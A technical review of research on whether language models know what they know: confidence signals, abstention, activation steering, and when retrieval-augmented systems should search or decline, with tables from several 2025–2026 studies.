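Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the initial embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the rest of the prompt or the model's later activations. These classifiers matched or exceeded the models' accuracy in all four comparisons. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier scored .57 and the model .48. The comparisons favour the classifiers, because they could learn from up to 450 examples while the models had 30 in the prompt. But since a classifier can do the task from two names alone, a model's success at it is not evidence of privileged access.

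Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, avoided this weakness by adding a pattern for a concept such as "bread" directly to a model's activations. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 percent of coherent replies, and it made no false reports in 30 trials without an injection. But it named the right concept no more than 14 percent of the time at any layer, and three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

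A model might use this kind of signal to detect that something is unusual, but the signal would not show which fact is missing. It may not even change when the model simply doesn't know a fact. Ashuach and colleagues cite earlier work that found that a model's internal states look the same when it recalls a false fact as when it recalls a true one.

### Privileged access to correctness

Privileged access can add little where models agree about what is hard. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how accuracy varied across subjects in 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to a model. Even when models saw the exact questions, their predictions of their own accuracy correlated at only .43 with their actual accuracy. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" did almost as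 well, at .40. The average accuracy of the other models was a far better predictor, at .83.

Models differ more on individual questions. Xiao and colleagues trained two large models to predict, from the question alone, whether each of them would answer correctly on MMLU. The table gives the AUROC.

| Predictor | Predicting Qwen 2.5 72B | Predicting Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .763 | .753 |
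| Llama 3 70B | .732 | .747 |

Xiao and colleagues found no particular advantage in a model predicting itself, because Qwen was the better predictor of both models. Averaging over the two targets removes the effect of Qwen's general strength, and self-prediction then scores .755 against .743 for predicting the other model, an advantage of about one point. Their comparisons of smaller models show advantages of the same size or less, and without confidence intervals we can't distinguish any of these from noise. The advantage disappeared when the predictors could also read the answers. Qwen judged Llama's answers with an AUROC of .875, while Llama judged its own with .788, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers.

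Ashuach and colleagues suspected that a real advantage was hidden because models are usually right on the same questions. They therefore trained probes on all questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

On the full test sets, a model's own activations predicted its success no better on average than the best outside model's did, but they did predict better on factual questions that divided the models. When the test included a fourth, larger model, this advantage was 1.5 to 3.4 points of AUROC for the original three models and was statistically significant in seven of nine cases. It was absent in the early layers and grew towards the later ones, as one would expect if it came from recalling facts. The advantage did not appear in mathematics, and on GSM1K the outside models' activations usually predicted better. This seems reasonable, since the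 difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on its structure, which any model can read.

A statistically significant advantage can still be of little use. The published percentages imply that the probes on the model's own activations had AUROCs of only about .50 to .57 on the factual questions on which the models differed, averaged over layers, and about .53 to .59 in the best layers. These questions are harder to predict than most because they tend to lie at the edge of what a model knows. Probes on larger models might do better.

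A related test removes the effect of shared difficulty without a second set of probes. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) compares two models' error scores on each item that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the score reflected only the difficulty they share, it would be higher for the erring model half the time, so a rate reliably above half must reflect something about the model.

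## Which signal governs a model's decision to abstain?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether language models use their confidence to decide when to decline a question (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They put a retrieval score and the model's confidence in the same equation, then altered a model's activations to raise or lower its confidence.

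### Four versions of one test

The researchers turned 1,000 hard factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset into multiple-choice questions with four options. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A language model wrote the three wrong options, which for this question are two other people's names and "Golden Gate".

In Phase 1, the model had to choose one of four options. Phase 2 repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. In Phase 3, the researchers changed the model's activations while it chose among the same five options. In Phase 4, they told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent.

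The main results come from GPT-4o. The researchers repeated most of the tests with Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They used Gemma for Phase 3 because that phase requires access to the activations. They left out Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4 percent of the questions in Phase 2, so the findings apply to models that abstain fairly often. All of these models are now old, and the researchers did not ask them to reason before answering.

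The Phase 2 prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and an instruction to abstain if no answer seemed clearly correct, although every question had a correct option. Abstention could therefore reflect the warning about trick questions rather than low confidence in the remembered answer. When Kumaran (2026) removed a similar warning from GPT-4o's prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, abstention fell from 72.2 to 34.6 percent.

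### Confidence and retrieval in one equation

The study's main measure of confidence is the probability that the model gives to its chosen option in Phase 1, before any prompt mentions abstaining. The raw probabilities were much too high, so the researchers divided each option's logit *z* by a constant τ before converting the logits to probabilities:

$$C=\frac{e^{z_{\text{chosen}}/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4}e^{z_i/\tau}}$$

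They chose τ using 1,000 other questions so that the probabilities would match how often the answers were right. For GPT-4o, τ was 4.1. If the chosen option's logit is 4.1 higher than each of the other options' logits, the raw probability is .95, but the rescaled one is .48. We call the rescaled figure the option probability to distinguish it from the confidence that a model states.

The researchers computed the retrieval score from the first 500 characters of up to three Wikipedia articles per question. The score is the highest cosine similarity between the question and any of these extracts, or 0 for the 320 questions where the search failed.

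They also wanted to know whether the difficulty or subject of a question could explain abstention. As a difficulty score, they used the share of 20 GPT-4o runs, each with the options in a different order, in which the model was right. Ten numbers summarised the embedding of the question. The full equation is a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{abstain})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_C C+\beta_D D+\beta_R R+\beta_1E_1+\cdots+\beta_{10}E_{10})}}$$

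Here *C* is the option probability, *D* the difficulty score, *R* the retrieval score and *E*₁ to *E*₁₀ the numbers from the embedding. The data determine the weights β.

The table gives pseudo-R² values and standardised effects for GPT-4o. Pseudo-R² measures how much better a predictor does than a guess based only on the overall abstention rate, where 0 is no improvement and 1 is perfect prediction. The standardised effect, taken from the full equation, is the size of the change (ignoring its sign) in the log-odds of abstaining when a predictor changes by one standard deviation.

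| Predictor | Pseudo-R² by itself, Phase 2 | Standardised effect, Phase 2 | Standardised effect, Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | .106 | .99 | 1.09 |
| Difficulty score | .019 | about .1 | .05 |
| Question embedding (strongest of ten numbers for the effects) | .017 | about .1 | .11 |
| Retrieval score | .005 | about .1 | .22 |

In Phase 2, the option probability had an effect on abstention about ten times as large as that of any other predictor. The retrieval score by itself was very weakly related to abstention, and its effect was no longer distinguishable from zero once the equation included the option probability (*p* = .18).

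In Phase 4, the model abstained somewhat less on questions with higher retrieval scores, and this effect was statistically significant. The analysis overstates the evidence because it treats 11,000 responses as independent, although they come from the same 1,000 questions at 11 thresholds. But even if the repeats added no information, the effect would still be about 2.6 standard errors from zero. So the retrieval score seems to be related to abstention, about a fifth as strongly as the option probability is.

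### What a tenth of a point of confidence does

With the option probability as the only predictor, its weight for GPT-4o was −4.87. A logistic curve is steepest where the chance of abstaining is one half, and its slope there is a quarter of the weight:

$$\frac{dP}{dC}=\beta_C\,P(1-P)=-4.87\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\approx-1.22$$

Near the middle of the curve, an increase of .1 in the option probability therefore lowers the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. With the published weights, an increase from .51 to .61 lowers that chance from 56 to 44 percent. The effect is smaller away from the middle, where an increase from .85 to .95 lowers the chance only from 20 to 13 percent.

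The paper is less clear about the option probability at which GPT-4o abstained half the time. It reports about 77 percent, based on an equation that also includes difficulty, but the weights from the equation with option probability alone give 56 percent. Adding difficulty made almost no difference to the predictions, so it should not move the figure by 21 percentage points. The slope is similar in both equations, so the uncertainty affects how cautious GPT-4o seems but not the conclusion that its confidence matters.

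A pseudo-R² of .106 also leaves most of the variation in abstention unexplained, and all the predictors together raise it only to .139. Some of the missing information is in the activations. In Gemma, a probe on the activations just before the answer in Phase 1 predicted later abstention well beyond what the option probability and the model's stated confidence predicted together. Difficulty, the retrieval score and the question embedding did not account for this additional information either, and the researchers don't know what it is.

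### A weak test of retrieval

The retrieval score was crude. Failed searches counted as 0 and successful ones averaged about .41, so roughly 60 percent of the variance in the score comes from whether the search worked. Some successful searches scored as low as −.165, which is lower than the score for a failure. A short extract from the start of an article would also often lack the detail that a SimpleQA question asks for. A better search, with a separate variable for failures, might have predicted abstention better.

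GPT-4o also never saw the retrieved text, so the score could be related to its decisions only indirectly, for example because Wikipedia covers subjects that also appear often in training data. The comparison does not show how a model weighs its confidence against documents in the prompt. Retrieved text can affect abstention when the model reads it, as Zhou and colleagues found with irrelevant passages.

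The difficulty score measures how often GPT-4o answers a question correctly without documents. Its correlation with the retrieval score was .034, too small to distinguish from zero with 1,000 questions. This retrieval score therefore indicated almost nothing about the model's closed-book competence, however it related to abstention. The study reports the correlation only in passing, but it may be the more useful result for the question of self-knowledge.

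### Changing the signal inside the model

A regression can't show that confidence causes abstention, because a third factor could affect both. In Phase 3, the researchers therefore used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs. To find a pattern for confidence, they calculated a margin for each question in a separate set, using the probabilities of the options in the Phase 2 prompt:

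$$m=\max(C_1,C_2,C_3,C_4)-C_{\text{abstain}}$$

They selected 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin questions from those Gemma answered correctly, and balanced each group so that no option number dominated. The average probability of the best answer was .64 in the high-margin group and .29 in the low-margin group. The pattern, **v**, is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt, like the probe direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.

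The researchers scaled **v** to 3 percent of the size of the activations and multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2. While Gemma answered 500 new questions, they added the result at one layer to raise confidence or subtracted it to lower confidence. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5 percent with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0 percent with the strongest push towards high confidence.

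This is strong evidence that the pattern **v** affects abstention, but weaker evidence that **v** represents confidence in an answer. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, which was .12 in the high group and .27 in the low group. The researchers in effect compared cases where Gemma was far from abstaining with cases where it was close, which built some effect on abstention into the method. They chose this contrast because steering usually works best with activations from the same kind of prompt.

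They also used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. One such variable was the shift in confidence, defined as the change in the highest answer probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Each unit of steering increased this quantity by .11, and each unit of the quantity changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15. The product of the two, calculated before rounding, is −.55, or 67 percent of steering's total effect of −.82. A change in the decision rule, meaning that the model became more or less likely to abstain at the same confidence, accounted for another 26 percent. (With a logistic curve, the separate effects do not add up exactly to the total.)

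The 67 percent figure has the same weakness as the margin. A model that always picks its most probable option will abstain when the abstention option has the highest probability. An intermediate variable that includes this probability almost restates the outcome, so it would account for a large share of the effect whatever the steering did. The share was 71 percent after the researchers controlled for difficulty, but that doesn't address this problem.

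Kumaran addressed part of this problem in the follow-up study, using Gemma 4 31B. This time Kumaran took the patterns from activations recorded before any prompt mentioned abstaining. One pattern came from questions with high and low stated confidence, and the other from questions with high and low option probability. Kumaran then removed from each pattern the part it shared with the other. Steering with either remaining pattern still changed how often the model abstained, though the stated-confidence pattern had a clear effect mainly towards more abstention. The unsteered model abstained on only about 15 percent of questions, which left little room for a decrease.

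### When the instructions set the threshold

Phase 4 changed the decision rule instead of the confidence. The prompt told the model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right and to abstain if that estimate fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold made all four models abstain more. For GPT-4o, adding the option probability to a regression that already included the threshold raised pseudo-R² from .105 to .241, while adding the retrieval score raised it only to .113.

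The models did not exactly follow the threshold given in the prompt. If they had, a model with an option probability of 80 percent would have been equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 80 percent. At that option probability, GPT-4o was equally likely to do either when the threshold was about 46 percent, so it often abstained when its option probability was well above the threshold. The corresponding threshold was about 54 percent for Gemma, 67 percent for Qwen and 76 percent for DeepSeek.

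With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made the model abstain most often at a threshold of 100 percent. The Gemma result therefore shows that the model can use a threshold, but doesn't show that it usually does.

### How many errors did abstaining prevent?

A model's confidence may determine when it abstains and still be a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong. When GPT-4o could abstain, it declined to answer 56.6 percent of the questions, but the accuracy of its answers rose only from 63.7 to 69.1 percent. Out of 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, and right answers fell from 637 to 300.

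| Model | Accuracy, no option to abstain | Abstention rate | Accuracy of answers given | AUROC of option probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | .746 | .546 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | .631 | .533 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | .681 | .559 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | .703 | .604 |

The AUROCs measure how well each signal separated right from wrong answers in Phase 1. (The accuracy of the answers given follows from the published shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen, 60.5 and 73.1 percent, which do not match those shares.)

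GPT-4o's choices of which questions to answer were worse than its option probability would have allowed. If the option probabilities of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of .746 would mean that answering only the 43.4 percent of questions with the highest option probabilities gave about 82 percent accuracy. This is a rough estimate, but it is far above the actual 69.1 percent. The paper also reports an AUROC of .90 for GPT-4o on the questions used to set τ. If that figure were typical, the gap would be even larger.

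Steering also did little to help Gemma pick the questions it could answer correctly, and mainly changed how often it answered. When steered most strongly towards low confidence, Gemma answered only a third of the questions and got 59.2 percent of those right. When steered most strongly towards high confidence, it answered 93 percent and got 53.7 percent of those right.

### Stated confidence and the readiness to answer

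Each model also rated its confidence in its Phase 1 answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (see table), but they helped predict abstention in all four models. For GPT-4o in Phase 2, a regression with the retrieval score, difficulty and question embedding had a pseudo-R² of .044. Adding the option probability raised it to .153, adding stated confidence instead raised it to .148, and adding both raised it to .215. Option probability and stated confidence correlated at only .32, so each added information the other lacked.

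A model's rating may therefore say more about whether it will stand by an answer than about whether the answer is right. Kumaran tested this idea with eight model configurations, four of which reasoned before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. A later prompt showed it the question and its answer again and asked whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran compared two AUROCs:

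$$\text{gap}=\mathrm{AUROC}(\text{abstention})-\mathrm{AUROC}(\text{correctness})$$

The gap for stated confidence averaged .16 over 46 tests and was about as large in models that reasoned. The gap for the option probability in models that did not reason averaged .015, which is not distinguishable from zero.

A positive gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its estimate is low, the estimate will match its decisions better than it matches the truth. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probability could predict. In models that did not reason, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC .64) but did not predict correctness (.49). This supports the view that the ratings partly reflect a readiness to answer that is unrelated to the evidence for the answer. However, the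 ratings and decisions may also match partly because both prompts show the model its earlier answer and ask it to judge that answer.

The activations of Gemma 4 31B are consistent with this view. A probe placed just after the answer predicted the later decision to abstain with an AUROC of .94, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. A probe at the same position predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only .66, and the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular.

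This follow-up is the closest thing to a replication of the original study, but one of the original researchers ran it, and it did not include a retrieval score. No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison between retrieval and confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) provides some independent support for the role of confidence. Models played a game in which they could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. After the analysis corrected for visible signs of difficulty, the models' choices were in most cases more closely related to the spread of their answer probabilities than their own confidence ratings were.

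However, the confidence that guides abstention need not be specific to the model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran (2026) collected yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 models on six benchmarks and tested whether models that differed in confidence also differed in performance. Moran found no significant evidence that they did in any subject. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could.

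### Do models abstain more when errors cost more?

A model that used its confidence well would become more cautious when mistakes were expensive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by telling models that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer cost λ points. With a probability *c* of being right, answering is worthwhile on average if

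$$c-(1-c)\lambda\ge 0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer if it is at least 50 percent confident. With a penalty of 10, the threshold rises to 91 percent, and with a penalty of 100, to 99 percent. But the models abstained at almost the same rate whether the penalty was 0.1 or 100. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, and telling them to use it when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

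These results seem to conflict with Phase 4, where models abstained more as the threshold rose. One likely reason is that the Phase 4 prompt stated the threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. The models and questions also differed, and Gemma's response to the Phase 4 prompts shows that wording can have a large effect. Both results are compatible with confidence affecting which questions a model declines and the prompt largely determining how many.

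Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether to count its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale that makes different penalties comparable, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −.688 to −.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −.517 to −.169. Every score was still negative, so the models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The rule can't compensate for overconfidence, and Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89 percent, with an average gap of about 50 points between confidence and accuracy.

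## When should a system go by retrieval, by the model's confidence or by both?

The more harm a mistake does, the surer a system should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and declining earns nothing. Under the rule that Wang and colleagues applied to stated confidence, the system should answer when its chance of being right is at least *k*/(*k* + 1), which is .8 when *k* is 4. Declining can also inconvenience the user, who may then have to ask a colleague. If declining loses *d* points, the threshold falls to (*k* − *d*)/(*k* + 1), which is .7 when *k* is 4 and *d* is one half.

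A developer can use either cosine similarity or the model's stated confidence by checking a sample of past answers and finding the level at which 80 percent of them were right. This check is needed because neither signal is a reliable probability of being right.

### Three products and 18 missing answers

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) scored three commercial RAG products this way in August 2026, with *k* set to 4. The products were from OpenAI (running GPT-5.4), Google (Gemini 3 Flash) and CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6). CustomGPT.ai employs the researchers. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and gave every product the same documents. Each product answered every question three times, and the prompts did not mention the scoring.

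The researchers checked the collection and found that 18 of the documents lacked the answer. They kept these unplanned gaps as a test, because a system that answers only from its documents should decline a question when the answer is missing from them. They counted any answer to these questions as wrong, even if it was true.

| System | Right, of all questions | Declined | Right when it answered | Answered when the documents lacked the answer | Score |
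|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | .862 |
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | .793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | .767 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | not applicable | −1.933 |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but some declined much more often than others. Google's product answered in 53 of its 54 attempts at the 18 questions, and 33 of those answers were true, presumably from the model's memory. That is 62 percent, below the threshold of .8. Even if the true answers had counted as right, the product would have lost 47 points on these attempts. It would have gained 13 if a mistake lost only as many points as a right answer gains. The researchers suspect that the same policy would do worse on private documents, where the model has nothing to remember, but they did not test this.

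CustomGPT.ai's product declined most often and still had the lowest score of the three, because most of its refusals were unnecessary. It declined 289 times when the collection contained the answer and 45 times when it did not. In 89 percent of the 289 cases it returned no sources, which suggests that it declines when its search finds nothing, though a refusal may also lack sources because there is nothing to cite. Declining when the search finds nothing protects against gaps in the documents but loses every answer that the search misses. It does little to prevent other mistakes, since 98 percent of the product's wrong answers came with sources.

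With *k* at 9, CustomGPT.ai's product overtook Google's, .645 to .588, but only because true answers from memory were counted as wrong. If they had counted as right, Google's product would have stayed ahead by about .03.

Eighteen questions are too few to separate OpenAI's product from CustomGPT.ai's. The researchers also found afterwards that their prompts had told the OpenAI and Google products, but not CustomGPT.ai's, to decline when the documents lacked an answer. They did not measure any model's confidence, so the test shows how each policy scored but not which signal would have produced a better one. The last row still shows the risk of letting the model decide when to answer, since GPT-5.4 without documents would have scored higher by declining every question.

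### What a perfect choice would gain

Before choosing a signal, a developer can work out how much any signal could gain. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, do this for the choice between answering from memory and answering with documents. Let *r* be the share of questions on which the documents turn a wrong answer into a right one, and *h* the share on which they spoil a right answer. A perfect chooser is right whenever either answer is right. Its accuracy is therefore *r* above that of never searching and *h* above that of always searching, and its advantage over the better of these two policies is

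$$\text{possible gain}=\min(r,h)$$

In the TriviaQA test by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, *r* was .10 and *h* nearly .13, so choosing perfectly when to search would have gained 10 points over never searching. If documents almost never spoil an answer, even flawless self-knowledge would add almost nothing over always searching.

### A test that confidence could not win

*Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* reports experiments in that situation, with the criteria for success written down beforehand. GPT-5.5 wrote questions from passages in two collections, one of scientific documents and one of encyclopedia articles, so the answer to each question was in a passage that the search could find. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,860 of these questions, with and without search. Fine-tuning the models on the collections had hardly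 improved what they could answer from memory.

| Model | From memory | With documents | Perfect choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.9% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.1% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.8% | 73.5% | 74.0% |

Always searching achieved at least 99.3 percent of the accuracy of a perfect choice between searching and memory, and at least 92 percent under every other way of marking the answers. The model's memory was right where the search failed on only 5 to 14 of the 2,860 questions, or on 96 (3.4 percent) under the most generous marking.

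Confidence failed here even though its AUROC, between .65 and .81, overlapped the usual range for factual questions. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the closed-book answer. It could separate a model's better guesses from its worse ones, but even the better guesses were mostly wrong. Among the 3 percent of answers in which Llama was most confident, 42 percent were right, compared with 81 percent when it had documents, so no confidence threshold could have improved on searching every time. AUROC only compares a model's answers with one another, so it can be fairly high even when all of them are worse than the alternative.

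Using both signals made the results worse. The researchers tested a policy that ranked answers with documents by answer-source similarity and answers from memory by confidence. For each question it chose the answer with the higher rank, after a fixed correction, and declined if both ranks were low. On the scientific documents, in a rerun that corrected an error in the prompt, the policy answered 80 percent of the questions and got 64.8 percent of those right. Always searching answered every question and got 75.0 percent right. The ranking was probably part of the problem, because answers with documents were right about ten times as often as answers from memory, so even a high-ranked answer from memory had a poor chance of being right.

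The same study tested the effect of leaving out confidence when choosing questions for training, which is a different task from answering them. To pick 32 questions, the researchers scored each one by how much the model's answers with and without documents differed, how closely the answer with documents resembled its source, and how unsure the model was without documents. On Gemma, the batch chosen using all three scores failed both tests set in advance, which were to beat the untrained version and to beat a random batch. The batch chosen without the confidence score passed both. The difference was about half a point on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the right answer, and it was distinguishable from chance in only one of three runs. On Llama, leaving confidence out never lowered the result and raised it in one of three runs. On Qwen, it made no detectable difference.

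Search has an advantage when someone writes the questions from the passages being searched, so the study can't show how useful the model's confidence is when the documents are incomplete. It does show that the model's memory isn't necessarily useful when search fails. When the search did not rank the right passage first, the tuned model answered correctly from memory only 4 to 8 percent of the time.

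### Deciding whether to search

A model's knowledge of its own competence is more useful when retrieved documents can either help or harm its answers. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a search is worthwhile if it removes more uncertainty than it adds. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 ways of deciding whether Llama 3.1 8B should search. Twenty-seven were established measures of uncertainty, such as the entropy of the answer's tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words. The other eight were more elaborate systems. DRAGIN, for example, monitors token probabilities as the model writes and may search several times. Rowen checks whether the model gives the same answer in English and Chinese.

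Each cell in the table gives accuracy, followed by the average number of model calls and searches per question.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% (1; 0) | 63.6% (1; 0) | 28.6% (1; 0) |
| Always search | 49.6% (1; 1) | 61.0% (1; 1) | 41.0% (1; 1) |
| Highest token entropy | 50.6% (1.7; .73) | 65.0% (1.2; .22) | 41.4% (2.0; .99) |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% (4.5; 2.24) | 66.6% (4.1; 2.06) | 43.0% (5.1; 2.56) |
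| Rowen, full version | 49.4% (55.0; 7.27) | 65.6% (53.4; 6.93) | 35.4% (59.8; 7.63) |
| Perfect decision | 60.8% (1.6; .55) | 73.6% (1.4; .36) | 46.0% (1.7; .71) |

On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which mostly ask for single facts, the entropy rule was slightly more accurate than either fixed policy. On TriviaQA it searched for only 22 percent of the questions, and DRAGIN needed more than three times as many model calls to score 1.6 points higher. But the entropy rule beat the better fixed policy by only 1.0 point on Natural Questions and 1.4 on TriviaQA, where the largest possible leads were 11 and 10 points. With 500 questions in each set, leads that small could be chance.

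HotpotQA is different because many of its questions require several facts. The entropy rule searched for 99 percent of them, so it gave nearly the same answers as always searching and wasted a model call on each. DRAGIN did better, but probably because it searched two or three times per question. The signal it uses to decide when to search was barely better than chance at predicting whether the closed-book answer was right, with an AUROC of .51 compared with .69 for the entropy measure.

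The published call counts also seem too low for the simple methods that measure agreement between sampled answers, because these methods need several samples per question and the counts appear to include only one. When the researchers fitted a rule on one dataset and applied it to another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4 percent, but the rule's estimates of what the model knew often worsened much more, and the number of searches tended to rise. The extra searches may have kept accuracy from falling further.

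In a test by the company MTS AI on 1,659 questions from users of a commercial system, choosing when to search could have saved many searches but barely improved the answers. Human raters scored the usefulness of each answer from 0 to 1. Never searching averaged .442 and always searching .736. Perfect choices about when to search would have raised the average only to .743, but with fewer than half the searches. None of the tested measures came close to saving that many searches while keeping the score that high. One skipped 9 percent of the searches and scored .728, and another skipped 58 percent but scored only .601.

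Training may make a model's confidence a better guide to when to retrieve. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), models trained to state their uncertainty triggered searches more effectively than DRAGIN and a similar system, and searched far less often. Asking a model without this training for its confidence worked poorly. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) proposes a trigger for models that reason at length. It combines the model's stated confidence and consistency with an external measure of how well the collection covers the names in a reasoning step.

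### The price of asking the model first

A rule based on closed-book confidence adds time that comparisons often leave out, because the model must answer every question from memory before the system can decide whether to search. Dong and colleagues measured this added time with two Qwen3 models. On one GPU, the 8-billion-parameter model took an estimated 107 milliseconds to answer a TriviaQA question from memory, while searching Wikipedia and answering from one passage took 132 milliseconds. The rule would therefore have to skip about 81 percent of searches before it saved any time over searching and reading one passage for every question.

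They also chose a stricter comparison than most. A confidence rule that reads half a passage per question on average was compared with a system that reads one passage for a random half of the questions. The rule did better in all seven of their settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. At one passage or more per question, it still gained substantially only when the system searched Wikipedia, where passages often turned right answers into wrong ones. The largest of these gains was 5.1 points, for the smaller model on TriviaQA (*r* was .147 and *h* .132 with five passages). In the settings where each question came with its own small pool of passages, *h* was below .04 and the rule gained at most about one point.

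When the researchers allowed both systems equal time instead of equal passages, the rule still did better in three of the seven settings. In all three, the search source was Wikipedia and the rule skipped most searches. One of these gains, for the larger model on Natural Questions, nearly disappeared under a stricter marking method.

The model's confidence was much less useful for deciding how many passages to read than for deciding whether to search. Among questions where a first passage changed the outcome, low confidence separated those the passage helped from those it harmed with an AUROC of .63 to .74. For the step from one passage to five, the range was .44 to .58. The retriever's similarity scores did better at this second decision in only two settings, with AUROCs of .69 and .61 against .50 and .44 for confidence. In such settings, a system could use the model's confidence to decide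 whether to search and the retriever's scores to decide how much to read.

### Harder questions, weaker confidence

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* reports that the confidence of Qwen 2.5 32B predicted its errors well on two standard medical exams, where always searching changed accuracy by only +2.4 and −1.4 points. On MedXpertQA, a specialist exam, always searching added 11.2 points, but confidence predicted errors no better than chance. Five methods of correcting the confidence signal raised its AUROC on that exam to .507 at best.

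The researchers then asked five larger models from 2026 to state their confidence. On MedXpertQA, the AUROCs ranged from .408 to .614. Qwen3.7-Plus dropped from .869 on the easiest exam to .614 on MedXpertQA, which fits the paradox. Kimi-K2.6 doesn't fit it well, because its stated confidence was already worse than chance on the easiest exam, at .461.

The formula for the possible gain makes the result less surprising, because a confidence rule could have gained little on any of the three exams. On MedXpertQA, documents spoiled 13 of 500 answers, so perfect decisions about when to search would have beaten always searching by only 2.6 points. On the other two exams, the possible gain was 3.4 and 2.2 points. These figures are approximate because the published counts of helped and spoiled answers don't quite match the changes in accuracy. Not searching lowered accuracy more on MedXpertQA than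 on the other exams, and an unreliable rule would often have caused that loss.

Many of the right answers on MedXpertQA may also have been lucky guesses, which no signal can predict. The model got 14.8 percent right on questions with ten options, where guessing would get 10 percent. The researchers advise searching by default until someone has checked the confidence signal on the kind of question users will ask. That seems right when retrieved documents rarely make answers worse. It would have been bad advice for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, where the model answered 68.2 percent of questions correctly from memory and 61.6 percent with five Wikipedia passages.

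### Reading confidence after the search

Once the model has read the documents, its closed-book confidence is out of date, and the system has to decide whether to show the model's answer. Joren and colleagues' rule, which combines a sufficiency check with the model's self-rating, applies at this stage.

*AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) combined three signals into one score: the model's certainty (weighted .7), the spread of the retriever's relevance scores (.25), and answer-source similarity (.05). For a small Qwen model, certainty was the average token probability. For Llama and Claude Haiku, it was the agreement among three sampled answers. If the score was below .6, the system added five more passages and tried again, up to three rounds in all. Each test had 200 questions.

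| Model and questions | Exactly right, high score | Exactly right, low score | AUROC, combined score | AUROC, certainty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, HotpotQA | 34.7% of 199 | 0% of 1 | .600 | .607 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HotpotQA | 51.6% of 155 | 22.2% of 45 | .644 | .651 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 36.5% of 181 | 0% of 19 | .682 | .769 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 57.6% of 139 | 0% of 61 | .733 | .776 |

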